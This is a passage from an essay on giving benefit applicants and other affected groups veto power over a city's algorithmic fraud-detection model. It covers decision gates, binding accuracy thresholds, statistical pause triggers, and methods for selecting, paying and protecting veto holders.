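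The recorded causes depend heavily on where researchers look. A case can have several.

| Source of cases | Number | Ended after deployment | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues, government systems | 61 | 31 | Official doubts about effectiveness (31), criticism or protest by civil society (26), critical media coverage (24), legal action (19) |
| Chappidi and Singh, incident database | 91 | 77 | Ethical concerns (81), stakeholder feedback (45 or 48), legal concerns (37 or 38) |
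| Chappidi and Singh, survey | 17, of which 12 abandoned | At most 3 | Development problems (14), organisational dynamics (9), lack of resources (9), stakeholder feedback (8), ethical concerns (3) |

Decisions to stop a system early are rarely made public, but the small survey suggests that the reasons are mostly practical. The most useful finding for veto holders is probably that 31 government systems ended partly because officials doubted they worked. A group that objects to a system as unfair may be more likely to succeed if it also demands evidence that the system works.

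### Where the gates go

Bachmann and colleagues, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, map eight points at which a public could make decisions together: whether to allow the use at all, the data, its labels, the type of model, the training objective, later adjustments to the model's behaviour, whether to deploy it, and the sources and principles that guide it while it runs. They match most of these to problems in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. For example, people could vote on the mix of data types, since few will have an opinion about individual records. Stakeholders might also rule out undesirable types of model without fully controlling the choice, which is close to a veto.

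Eight separate vetoes would be too many for the city. Data, labels, model type and objective also depend on one another, and developers go back and forth between them, so it makes more sense to approve them together. That leaves five gates:

1. Whether to build the system at all.
2. The target variable and value targets, along with the data.
3. Launch.
4. A change of use or a major update.
5. Continued operation.

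The fifth is an addition to the map, because Bachmann and colleagues leave the monitoring of running systems out of their framework.

### Whether to build at all

At this gate, a veto can still change any choice, including the decision to use a model at all. The city might instead simplify the forms that cause honest mistakes, or hire two more investigators.

The holders need to see those alternatives in writing. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that want to use AI agents, includes a charter for each proposed use. The charter covers the intended outcomes, measurable conditions for success, the people affected, the people accountable, and a credible alternative such as conventional automation or a service delivered by people. Without a stated alternative, holders would compare the model with an ideal.

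They also need to know how earlier systems turned out elsewhere. Redden and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing a system explain publicly how they are dealing with the failures of earlier ones. For a fraud model, these would include systems in Michigan and Australia that wrongly accused thousands of people, and a third that a Dutch court ruled in 2020 had violated human rights. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) adds documents for the discussion itself, including terms of reference, a list of stakeholders with the reasons for including them, lay and technical summaries of the system, and a log of arguments and counter-arguments.

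*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) offers a full procedure for this gate, developed with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups. Its 132 questions cover four topics: goals and intended use (52 questions), societal and legal considerations (38), data and modelling (18), and how the agency will govern the tool (24). One question is what evidence the agency has that the problem exists and that technology could fix it. Another is what new problems a tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly.

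The agency works through the questions in four stages:

1. A facilitator picks the topics and invites people. Societal and legal questions call for a wide range of participants, whereas data questions may need only developers.
2. The participants hold a workshop. Each topic has a shorter list of recommended questions, and participants can swap in others. The facilitator records disagreements and turns unanswered questions into tasks.
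3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with the group's replies.
4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum, and publishes what it will do about the concerns people raise.

One developer's story shows why an agency might want this. Agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud in cases that nobody yet suspected. The developer thought they saw it as a "cool thing we could do", and realised that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. Asking whether a perfect tool could create problems elsewhere would have revealed this quickly.

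The guidebook doesn't give anyone a veto, so an agency could record every objection and still build the system. The researchers designed it for agency staff. Community advocates helped write the questions, but in the current version the public joins only at stage four, after the group has made its recommendation. An early draft required participants to reach consensus before moving on, but the researchers dropped this requirement because participants found it impractical and unnecessary.

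The procedure would need two changes to become a decision gate. Outside groups would join the workshop in stage two, and the project would get no data or money until the veto holders had signed the report. Nobody has yet shown that the guidebook leads to better decisions, with or without these changes. Kawakami and colleagues say the guidebook needs testing in practice.

The first gate need not require many resources. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) is for organisations without large technical teams, and relies on focused conversations with the people a system is most likely to affect, ideally while the project is still an idea. But many organisations seem to have no first gate, since few of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported any formal process for deciding whether to build.

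The same objection is harder to accommodate at every later gate. Kawakami and colleagues point out that once a team has invested in an idea, its members may resist looking at alternatives. But veto holders know the least at the first gate, and if they block the fraud model there, nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

### Approving a system on conditions

Bachmann and colleagues offer a good answer to that problem by making the authorisation conditional. Many people would accept a proposed system if it turned out to be accurate and fair enough. In their example, stakeholders might accept software that filters job applications only if its developers can show that its bias is low, which nobody can do before the software exists. So the stakeholders choose a small set of metrics, set a binding threshold for each, and let the developers build the system, which must meet the thresholds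 before anyone can deploy it.

Suppose the city's groups set three conditions. The model may cause the city to investigate no more than 400 honest applicants a year, at least 30% of its flags must be correct, and no flag may freeze a payment before a caseworker has read the file. The developers test the finished model on last year's applications. If 150 of the 500 applications it flags are fraudulent, the city would investigate 350 honest people and 30% of the flags would be correct, so the model passes. If only 90 are fraudulent, it fails, with 410 honest people investigated and 18% of flags correct.

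The second condition matters in that case. If the only limit were the ceiling of 400 honest applicants investigated, the city could make the weak model pass by checking 450 people instead of 500. If 85 of those were fraudulent, the city would investigate 365 honest applicants, which is under the ceiling, even though the model was no better.

This arrangement protects both sides because, once the city has spent the money, it can't lower the standard and the groups can't raise it. But it depends on three things.

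The thresholds have to be compatible. Fairness measures can conflict, so three organisations that each insist on a different one may have blocked the project without saying so, and perhaps without knowing it. Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing metrics and thresholds together, and combining people's preferred thresholds into one number is a separate problem.

Somebody also has to decide whether the system has passed. A result may be close to the threshold, or the wording may be ambiguous, so Bachmann and colleagues expect that the stakeholders may need to make a second collective decision at launch.

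The metrics also have to measure something other than the target variable. If the city trains its model on orders to repay money and counts a flag as correct whenever it leads to such an order, a model that mostly catches people who misread a form will pass easily. The US hospital algorithm would have met any reasonable threshold for predicting costs, so only a threshold based on patients' health would have stopped it.

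The target variable therefore belongs at the same gate as the conditions, where a veto can still change what the model predicts, which data it learns from, and what counts as good enough. Veto holders need a plain definition of the target, examples of people it would misclassify, a list of the data, and a comparison of two or three possible targets, like the comparison that exposed the hospital algorithm's bias.

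Some projects should end at this gate because nobody can measure the target. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey gave up on a system to identify high-risk labour operations while the team was still turning the problem into a task for a model. In another case, an organisation that also could not measure its target, criminality, abandoned its prediction algorithm only after developing it.

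Changing the target later requires new data, training and tests, while the old version may remain in use. Johnson and colleagues describe a model from the company Epic that several hundred US hospitals had adopted to predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. After independent investigations found flaws, Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target.

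### Launch

By launch, veto holders can change how the city uses the model more easily than they can change the model itself. They can insist on fewer checks, a milder consequence for being flagged, or a smaller pilot, or they can refuse the launch altogether.

The most important document is a test report that compares the results, broken down by group, with each agreed condition. Someone other than the developers should write it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an external review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and Redden and colleagues report that the review informed the state's decision not to go ahead. Veto holders should also see the instructions for staff, since a model that passes its tests can still do harm if caseworkers treat every flag as proof.

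Outsiders can sometimes produce their own evidence. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care. They could do this because the state had published its plans in advance. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who gave such notice sometimes abandoned a system before it could hurt anyone.

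A refusal at this gate wastes the investment in development, and everyone involved knows it. Officials who have spent two years on a model will have good reasons to read an ambiguous result generously. This is the best argument for setting the thresholds earlier.

Organisations can also avoid a veto over a launch by calling the launch a pilot. Pilots can still affect real families, as Oregon's four-year pilot did. The city's veto should therefore apply before the pilot starts, and the approval should state the district, the number of applicants and the end date. Extending the pilot to the whole city would need consent again.

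### New uses and general-purpose models

A system that was acceptable for one purpose may not be for another. If the city's model ranks applications for a phone call, and the housing department then wants to use the scores to decide who gets a flat, the people affected and the consequences of a mistake both change. Veto holders need to see the new purpose, the new group of people and fresh test results for that group. They can then still limit the scores to their original use, but if the veto comes late, two departments will have built their work around the model.

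Bachmann and colleagues conclude that effective control requires separate authorisation for each use of an AI system, since organisations commonly repurpose these systems. Separate authorisation is hardest with general-purpose models, such as large language models, because an organisation can use the same model to draft letters, summarise files and judge whether an applicant's story sounds plausible.

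Suppose the city buys access to a language model so that caseworkers can summarise long letters. Six months later, a caseworker starts asking it which letters look dishonest. The city now has a second fraud detection system, but nobody has chosen a target variable, collected data or signed a contract for it. Every gate described so far is triggered by an event in a project, so a use that starts without a project triggers none of them.

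*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that, in policing, general-purpose models are cheap and easy to deploy largely because adopters can skip the development work that used to make them confront accuracy, bias and accountability. It recommends preferring narrow, purpose-built tools where they are viable, requiring independent evidence before deployment for each specific use, and creating a central safety body that can enforce its conclusions.

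Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that affected people face a "participatory ceiling" if they try to block a general-purpose model itself. A model meant for almost every purpose has no definite set of affected people, and the company that makes it answers to no particular community. The researchers found that existing ways for outsiders to contribute, such as rating a model's answers or voting on its principles, gave participants little say over whether a company develops the model or what data it uses.

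They propose working at two other levels. The "surface" is one specific use, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. The "subfloor" sits between the surface and the underlying model, and consists of shared rules and technical tools for a whole field, such as reproductive health. In the city's case, applicants could veto each use by the welfare department, while welfare departments across the country might agree with claimants' organisations on a common rule that language models may not judge honesty.

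A shared rule of that sort would save a lot of work, because it quickly becomes absurd to ask for consent to every use, including a caseworker's use of a language model to correct spelling. The city could get one approval for low-stakes tasks such as drafting and translation, and require separate consent for any use that ranks people, scores them or affects their payments. But a low-stakes task can become a high-stakes one, for example when a summary of an applicant's letter leaves out the sentence that explains why a form was late.

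Vetoes over particular uses also can't fix the underlying model. Suresh and colleagues note that a model adapted to a task inherits the limitations and biases of the original. The city's groups could refuse to let their welfare department use the model, but could not make the company retrain it.

The law may help identify uses that need consent. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Veto holders should therefore ask for those documents. If the provider excludes decisions about benefits, the city should not use the system for them.

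### Major updates

Updates need a different rule, because many fix problems, as the hospital algorithm's did. The city could rerun the agreed tests on the same set of old cases after each update. If the model still meets every threshold, the update goes ahead and the holders receive the results. A new target, a new type of data, a harsher consequence or a different underlying model would need consent regardless of the test results. The contract would have to require the supplier to announce such changes, or the city might not notice that it has a new model.

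The veto holders need a list of the changes and both sets of results. If they object late, the city may have to return to the old version, so the contract should also require that version to stay available for a few months.

### Stopping a system that is already running

A veto over a running system protects people from future decisions but does not undo past ones. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a deployed algorithm did not reconsider what they had already decided with it. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody rescreened rejected job applications or reopened closed child-welfare investigations. But after protests, British exam boards withdrew all the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned, and a legal settlement in Idaho restored home-care budgets that an algorithm had cut. The city should agree before launch which past decisions it will review if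 it has to stop using the system.

Without a veto, stopping a system can take years. Australia's automated debt-collection scheme, robodebt, ran for nearly four years. Redden and colleagues write that robodebt and Michigan's fraud system continued for years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. In Idaho, the lawyers for people who had lost home care spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. Arkansas abandoned a similar algorithm after three years and had to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others who had lost care received nothing.

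**A fallback service.** A right to stop a system is of little use if stopping it also stops the service. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone product such as a chatbot much more easily than an algorithm that other procedures depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials scrambled to create a new process. The US National Eating Disorders Association had dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot gave harmful advice, so the obvious fallback was gone. Johnson and colleagues recommend planning and budgeting for a back-up. For the city, this means keeping enough investigators who can choose cases without the model, and having them do so for a week each year to check that they still can.

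**Expiry dates.** *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause when they introduce AI systems that make decisions about people, so that approval lapses on a fixed date. The public body then has to make the case for keeping the system, whereas under an ordinary veto applicants have to gather evidence against it while it runs. This gives the public body a reason to pay for an independent evaluation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of its decisions, reports that such evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are comparatively rare.

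Expiry has a drawback too, because even a system that works well will end if the groups can't agree to renew it. A single short automatic extension would give them time to negotiate without letting the city run the model indefinitely.

**Who may order a pause.** A pause is easier to reverse than a permanent stop, so more people can safely be allowed to order one. This power should not belong only to the managers who run the system, because they have reasons to doubt bad news. When a user posted the eating-disorder chatbot's harmful advice, an executive of the association accused her of lying, then later retracted this. Outside bodies sometimes step in, as when the supervisory body for Belgium's police held an inquiry and then asked for a temporary halt to facial recognition at an airport.

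The city could let its data protection officer pause the model for 14 days on credible evidence of serious harm, and require the veto holders' consent to restart it after that. For problems it can measure, the city could agree on a trigger, a condition that allows or requires a pause, instead of relying on anyone's judgement. In either case, it should write down what must change before the model returns. Practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey often expected their organisations to revisit an abandoned project, for instance when staff had "more time".

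### A trigger for the city's model

Suppose the city has agreed that a flag will lead only to a phone call, so it now flags many more people than in the earlier examples. The groups want to know whether the model treats people with irregular earnings worse than people with steady wages. They compare the wrongful-flag rate for both, the share of honest applicants whom the model flags. If the rate for irregular earners is at least 5 percentage points higher in any month, the city must pause the model.

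Suppose the model treats the groups equally and flags 20% of honest applicants in each. The observed rates will still differ by chance in any one month. With *n* people in each group and a true rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the difference (its typical size from chance) is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 people per group, this is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 4 percentage points. A 5-point gap is 1.25 standard deviations, and chance produces a gap at least that large, in a given direction, in about 11% of checks.

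With 1,000 people per group, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 points and the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

Monthly checks make the problem much worse. If each check has about an 11% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a perfectly even-handed model has about a 74% chance of being out of action at least once in its first year.

| Honest applicants per group in each check | False alarm in one check | At least one false alarm in 12 checks | Chance that one check catches a true gap of 10 points (20% and 30%) |
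|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 74% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | Over 99% |

Larger checks are better in every column, but they take longer. If 200 honest people with irregular earnings apply each month, the city needs five months to reach 1,000, and a biased model would run during all five months.

The city could also cut false alarms by pausing only after two bad months in a row, which lowers the chance of a false alarm over the year from 74% to about 11%. However, a real problem would then last at least one month longer. Or the city could set two thresholds, so that a 5-point gap starts a review of the flagged files and a 10-point gap pauses the model at once. Chance produces a 10-point gap in only 0.6% of checks with 200 people per group, or about 7% of years. In both cases, the groups should settle the rule before launch, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

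The check also needs data that the groups may not want the city to hold. The migrants' organisation wants country of birth kept out of the model, but nobody can compare wrongful flags for migrants and non-migrants without recording who is a migrant. The city could keep that information in a separate file that the model and the caseworkers can't access.

### An open veto or a list of grounds

An open veto lets its holders block a decision for any reason, while a restricted veto lets them do so only on grounds listed in advance, as in Sahoo and colleagues' proposal for military uses of research. The city's list might include a missed threshold, a breach of the law, an undisclosed change to the target or data, and a failure to hand over the agreed documents. The last ground is easy to overlook, but it gives officials a strong reason to produce the documents.

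Listing the grounds for a veto makes it predictable. The city knows what it has to do to get approval, and a group can't hold up a harmless system to win a concession on something else. Clear rules also seem to work faster. Johnson and colleagues found that explicitly banning a type of algorithm through new rules took far less time and money than challenging one in court under existing laws.

But a list covers only the harms that its writers thought of. If a patients' group could have vetoed the hospital algorithm only for unequal accuracy, it could not have blocked the algorithm, which would have passed that test. A list also leaves out people who object to having the system at all. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance system can still violate civil rights, so no accuracy threshold would satisfy its critics. Whoever writes the list also has a good deal of control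 over when the veto can be used.

An open veto makes most sense at the first gate, when little money is at stake, the disagreement is mostly about values, and the city can come back with a different proposal. After that, the city has spent money relying on an approval, and there are test results to argue about, so it is fairer to limit vetoes to listed grounds. Those grounds should include serious harm that nobody foresaw, and someone other than the city should judge the evidence.

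The open veto should return when a model is put to a new use. The housing applicants whom the fraud scores would affect had no part in approving the model for welfare or in choosing the grounds on that list.

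## Choosing who holds the veto

The housing applicants can hold a veto only if somebody has noticed them, decided that they matter, and found people to speak for them, which often doesn't happen. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. For the general public the figures were 28% and 4%, so at least six in seven of those whose systems affected the public had not involved it. These gaps are large, though the percentages are rough because the researchers recruited most respondents through a paid survey platform.

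An organisation can do better with a procedure that doesn't depend on whom the developers happen to know:

1. List everyone the system could affect.
2. Sort them by how badly it could harm them and how easily they could avoid it.
3. Decide who gets a veto and who gets only a voice, meaning that the organisation has to consult them.
4. Choose representatives.
5. Publish the reasons, and let people object if the list omits them.

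### Listing the people affected

ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI System Project* (2025), a draft guide, recommends treating any stakeholder list an organisation makes by itself as incomplete and "always open". Its tools include a diagram of concentric rings, with the development team near the centre and society at the edge.

The city could also trace what follows a wrongful flag. If a frozen payment leads to missed rent, the landlord loses income and the applicant's children may have to move. Tracing the training data back to its source adds the people whom the city investigated years ago, many of whom no longer claim benefits.

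These former applicants resemble the "secondary stakeholders" whom *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. Based on interviews with 12 of them, the paper describes three types: reluctant data contributors, who would withdraw their data if they could; activists, who campaign for better treatment with little support; and well-intentioned practitioners, who try to inform people and get their consent but can't reach everyone. The paper argues that meaningful participation requires information first, then consent, and then agency, the capacity to shape the outcome.

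A volunteer moderator who knew that her work was helping to train language models could either put up with it or leave her online community. A paid moderator took a job that recruiters had called slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. By contrast, a clinician who labelled mental health sessions for an AI company could turn down the ones she found too hard.

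Twelve interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they suggest that a right to refuse a task or withdraw one's own data would address most of the complaints more directly than a collective veto over a whole system. A collective veto would also be hard to organise. One researcher wrote blog posts to inform the people whose public data she used, but found this "hollow" because she couldn't know whether the posts reached them.

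### Being affected and being subject to a decision

Political philosophers use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs in the deciding group. Valentini sets out three answers in *Who Should Decide?*. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects and nobody else. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to the decision. The affinity principle, which has less support, gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. A landlord who loses rent is affected by the city's model but not subject to it, while a benefit applicant is both. A recently arrived migrant might not qualify under the affinity principle.

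*The Right to AI* (2025) takes the first view, arguing that people need a say over AI because it influences matters such as loans and university admissions. But this principle covers almost everyone, since every taxpayer gains or loses a little from the fraud model. Who is affected also depends on what the city decides. Migrants, for example, have much less at stake if the model ignores languages and country of birth. The city therefore can't finish the list of affected people without first making some of the choices those people are supposed to make.

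The all-subjected principle is easier to apply because the city knows whose applications the model will score. But it excludes the applicants' children, who suffer when the payments stop.

Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues for settling three questions together: whom decisions apply to, who belongs to the deciding body, and which issues it may decide. This is useful for designing a veto, because a broad group of veto holders is easier to accept if their power covers only a few issues. Landlords could have a say on how long the city may freeze a payment, but not on the training data.

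Both principles concern who should have a say in a decision. A veto lets its holder block the decision, so giving someone a veto requires a stronger justification than that the decision affects them.

### Power, legitimacy, urgency and harm

Management researchers have a different set of tests. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, apply four of them to AI:

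- **Power** is the ability to impose one's will on others.
- **Legitimacy** is influence that seems justifiable even to the people whose behaviour it affects.
- **Urgency** is how soon somebody must deal with a claim.
- **Harm** is how badly the project could damage someone's interests.

Under the theory behind the first three tests, anyone who meets at least two of them is an important stakeholder. Jauhar and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit crimes. Groups that can represent the prisoners qualify because the prisoners face direct harm and have urgent claims. Judges qualify because they make the final decision, and experts in prediction qualify because they can assess whether the output is valid.

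Counting how many tests a stakeholder meets is a poor way to assign vetoes, though. A government department easily meets the tests of power and legitimacy, but it can already stop the project. In another of their examples, an AI system helps doctors diagnose cancer. The doctors have power and legitimacy, while patients qualify through harm because a wrong output could kill them. When vetoes are assigned, potential harm should carry the most weight, and a stakeholder's existing power should count against them.

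Jauhar and colleagues admit that their classifications are subjective, but think this is unlikely to matter as long as a stakeholder is included somehow. That may be true of consultation, but the subjectivity does matter when the classification determines who can block a project.

### A prison owner and an alien legislator

In a later paper, *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) test definitions of "stakeholder" by checking whom they include. They start with value-sensitive design, a method for building technology around people's values. It defines a stakeholder as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, and designers are supposed to value every stakeholder's perspective. In the paper's imaginary case, judges sentencing a defendant use a system that predicts whether the defendant will reoffend.

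Under this definition, a judge and the owner of a for-profit prison are both stakeholders in a system that predicts reoffending. The owner makes more money if the system overpredicts it. Ajmani and colleagues consider it absurd to count the owner as a stakeholder, and conclude that the definition is too broad.

The researchers also find the definition too narrow. Legislators make sentencing policy, but the system may not affect them personally. For a clearer case, the researchers imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected but who lives light years away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. The definition excludes the alien despite its authority.

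Their first solution is to count only legitimate stakeholders, meaning those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner and, they argue, includes the alien. Their second solution keeps the broad definition but follows critical race theory in giving priority to marginalised groups, so a convicted person from a racial minority takes precedence over the prison owner.

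The first repair has two weak steps. The prison owner fails the test only because the owner has no contract, so a prison company that bought the system would pass. The alien's election gives it authority over the system, but doesn't mean that the alien is owed anything. The paper's "legitimacy" combines a claim to protection with a right to govern. In the city, the applicants' claim to protection is a reason to give them a veto, and the elected council's right to govern is a reason to let it decide whether that veto exists.

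Treating the prison owner as a stakeholder also seems less absurd if stakeholders can be consulted without getting a veto. Asking the owner how the system would affect business could reveal who profits from its errors, but it would be indefensible to let the owner block a more accurate version.

The second repair helps when a marginalised group is in conflict with a powerful one, but not when two marginalised groups are in conflict with each other. For example, disabled applicants might want the model to use health records so that it can allow for their circumstances, while migrants might want it to use as little personal data as possible.

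### Five hard cases

A reasonable rule for the city would be to give a veto to people who face serious harm from the system, can't easily avoid it, and have no other way to stop it. Everyone else on the list would be consulted but could not veto the system.

| Case | Affected? | Subject to the model's decisions? | Tests met | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in the supplier | Yes, financially | No | Power | Voice |
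| Vendor | Yes, financially | No | Power, and legitimacy through the contract | Voice |
| Applicants' children | Yes, seriously | No | Legitimacy, urgency, harm | Veto, through representatives |
| Future applicants | Yes | Not yet | Legitimacy, harm | Veto, through recent applicants |
| Applicants who want the system | Yes | Yes | Legitimacy, urgency | A share in the applicants' veto |

The investor loses money if the city cancels, but accepted that risk in the hope of profit and can invest elsewhere. The vendor has a contractual right to be paid, but not to decide whether the city should use the product. Both should answer questions, especially the vendor, which probably knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone.

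Children can't negotiate with a welfare department, so some of the representatives should be parents, perhaps alongside a child-poverty organisation. Landlords also lose from wrongful freezes, but any rule that protects applicants from them protects their landlords too, so landlords don't need a separate veto.

Nobody can recruit future applicants, so the closest substitute is people who applied in the past two years. But a recession could bring in thousands of self-employed people who have never claimed before and whose earnings the model would flag as suspicious. An expiry date on the decision gives some protection, because whoever is applying at that time can then decide again.

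The group that wants the system is the hardest case. Suppose some honest applicants wait three months for a decision because investigators spend their time on the wrong files. A good model would help them, but they can't use a veto to get one. If every subgroup of applicants had its own veto, any subgroup that objected could block the system for everyone. It seems fairer to give all applicants one veto, held by a single council that includes both applicants who want the system and applicants who object to it. The blocking rule sets how many members must object.

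Under this approach, the disability and migrants' organisations would mostly act through seats on the applicants' council. A separate veto makes sense when a choice puts one group at particular risk, such as using data on the languages people speak. Caseworkers' claims arise from their jobs, so a union or works council may be a better channel. The finance department can already withhold money, and the data protection officer can pause the model. The residents' panel would be consulted but would not hold a veto, because few of its members are likely to face an investigation.

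Jauhar and colleagues also suggest matching stakeholders to project stages by expertise. They discuss an "hourglass" model from constitution-making, with wide participation at the start and end and a smaller group in between. Some people they consulted objected that nobody can know in advance when a participant will have something useful to say. The US hospital algorithm supports this objection. Its harm came from the choice of target variable, which an hourglass model would leave to the smaller group, so the applicants' council should keep its veto at every gate.

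### How projects recruit people now

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited outside participants, and interviewed five researchers. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants in only five. Most projects recruited people who would use the system (24) or who created or labelled its data (23). Only 14 recruited people the system would make decisions about. Some projects left out groups that were hard to engage and only indirectly connected to the system, such as patients in a project building a tool for health-care workers.

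Projects most often reached participants through organisations (22 projects), followed by advertising, social media and similar channels (17), personal networks (10) and events (6). All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Recruiting outside these networks often failed. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits and found no partner. Another interviewee left out a group because logistics such as ethics approval could have added years to the study, but regretted it and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

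Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kallina and Singh in which 70% of the practitioners interviewed said their samples lacked inclusivity. The practitioners found some groups difficult to identify and contact, and said these groups had little incentive to take part.

Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so the counts don't represent the whole field, and they interviewed no community groups. Twenty of the 37 projects left out how they recruited at least one group. Still, the results fit the 2025 survey by Kallina and colleagues, in which practitioners involved end-users more often than any other outside group. A real veto might attract people who see no point in another workshop, but nobody seems to have tested this.

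### Filling the seats

The city could fill the seats on the applicants' council in five ways.

| Method | Mandate | Independence | Knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing organisations | Good for members, weak for others | Depends on their funding | High | Low |
| Election by applicants | Strong if enough people vote | High | Varies | High |
| Selection by lot | Equal chance for everyone, but no votes | High | Low at first | Fairly high |
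| Open call | Weak | Varies | Often high | Low |
| Appointment by the developer | None | Low | Varies | Very low |

**Existing organisations** have staff, contacts and experience of many cases. A migrants' organisation may have seen fifty frozen payments, while a single applicant has seen only their own. But it also has its own priorities, and may depend on a city grant that a veto would put at risk.

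**Elections** give the clearest mandate, but candidates would have to tell the public that they claim benefits. If only 300 of 10,000 applicants voted, the city could also easily dismiss the winners as unrepresentative.

**Selection by lot** depends on whose names go into the draw. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues that AI projects should begin with the people most likely to be harmed, and warns that a random sample of the public may dilute their concerns. For example, if 10,000 of the city's 500,000 residents apply for benefits, applicants make up 2% of the population, and a random panel of 24 residents has about a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) of including none of them.

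Drawing only from recent applicants solves that problem but can still leave out minority groups. A group that makes up 10% of applicants would be absent from a random panel of 12 about 28% of the time. The city can prevent this by reserving seats if it knows which applicants belong to each group.

**Open calls** attract people with spare time and strong opinions. The strong opinions are acceptable, since people the city has wrongly investigated are likely to have them, but applicants with two jobs and no childcare will rarely volunteer.

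**Appointment by the developer** is the worst way to choose who holds a veto. One practitioner told Kallina and colleagues about pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from stakeholders. A developer who appoints the veto holders can get those answers without pressuring anyone, by choosing people who are likely to agree.

A mixture of random selection and nomination would probably work best. The city could fill eight of 12 seats by lot from recent applicants and let organisations nominate people for the other four. The members chosen by lot would know what it is like to apply now, and the nominees would know how to read an official report.

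No method removes disagreements within a community. The migrants' organisation might consist mainly of people who arrived 20 years ago and speak the local language well, while the model's worst errors fall on recent arrivals. Disabled applicants with steady incomes may like a model that mostly flags irregular earnings, while those who do casual work may hate it. An organisation that nominates a member should say how it decided, how many people took part, and which of its members disagreed, so that the city can tell whether an objection comes from the community or only from the organisation's chairperson.

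### Pay, terms and removal

Suppose the council's twelve members meet ten times a year, and each meeting takes each member six hours, including the reading. Paying them $20 an hour for those 720 hours costs $14,400 a year. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations and their staff also need to be paid for their time and for coordinating everyone else. The money should come from a separate fund that the welfare department can't cut after a veto.

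Fees paid to benefit applicants could reduce their benefits. The fees could also count as irregular earnings, which might get the applicants flagged by the model they are supposed to supervise. The city has to exempt the fees from both the benefit calculation and the count of irregular earnings before anyone joins.

Terms should last long enough for members to see a project through. If development takes two years, a one-year term means nobody who approved the target variable will still be on the council at launch. Three-year terms, with a third of the seats changing each year, would keep some members who remember earlier decisions without letting members grow too close to the officials they meet every month. Members should be able to finish a term after they stop claiming benefits, or the council would keep losing people who find jobs.

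Applicants are on the council because they have a personal stake in the model, so that stake can't count as a conflict of interest. Members who are paid by the vendor or a competing supplier do have a conflict, and should have to declare it and step aside. Organisations should declare their city grants, but excluding every organisation that has one might leave nobody to nominate.

Whoever chose a member should be able to recall them. An organisation can replace its nominee, and voters can petition for a new election. Members chosen by lot have no organisation or voters to recall them, so an independent body should be able to remove them, but only for misconduct or prolonged absence. The welfare department should have no power to remove anyone. Because it decides members' benefits, they also need protection from retaliation, for instance by having another office handle their files.

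### Who chooses the choosers

Somebody has to decide that applicants get a council and landlords don't, and a council can't make that decision before it exists. Miller describes the general problem that democratic procedures apparently can't establish the units that use them. *Democratic boundary problem* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in the 1970s that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected this problem.

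In companies, insiders usually make the choice. When Kallina and colleagues asked practitioners who decides which stakeholders to involve and how, 44% named the developer team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics.

Jauhar and colleagues suggest that legislation could define who counts as a legitimate stakeholder. Indian law already does something similar for land. In certain protected areas, the state needs the consent of the village assembly, the Gram Sabha, before it acquires land. When it acquires land for a private company's project with a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent. Because the law names the veto holders, the company that wants the land can't pick them. Naming them is easier for land, because officials can usually identify the families on it, whereas a prediction model may affect people nobody has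 thought of.

The city council could pass a similar rule that sets the tests for holding a veto and reserves the first seats for benefit applicants. An independent body, such as an ombudsman, would apply the tests to everyone else. The council's elected members would still decide who selects the veto holders, but in public and before anyone knew which system would be proposed.

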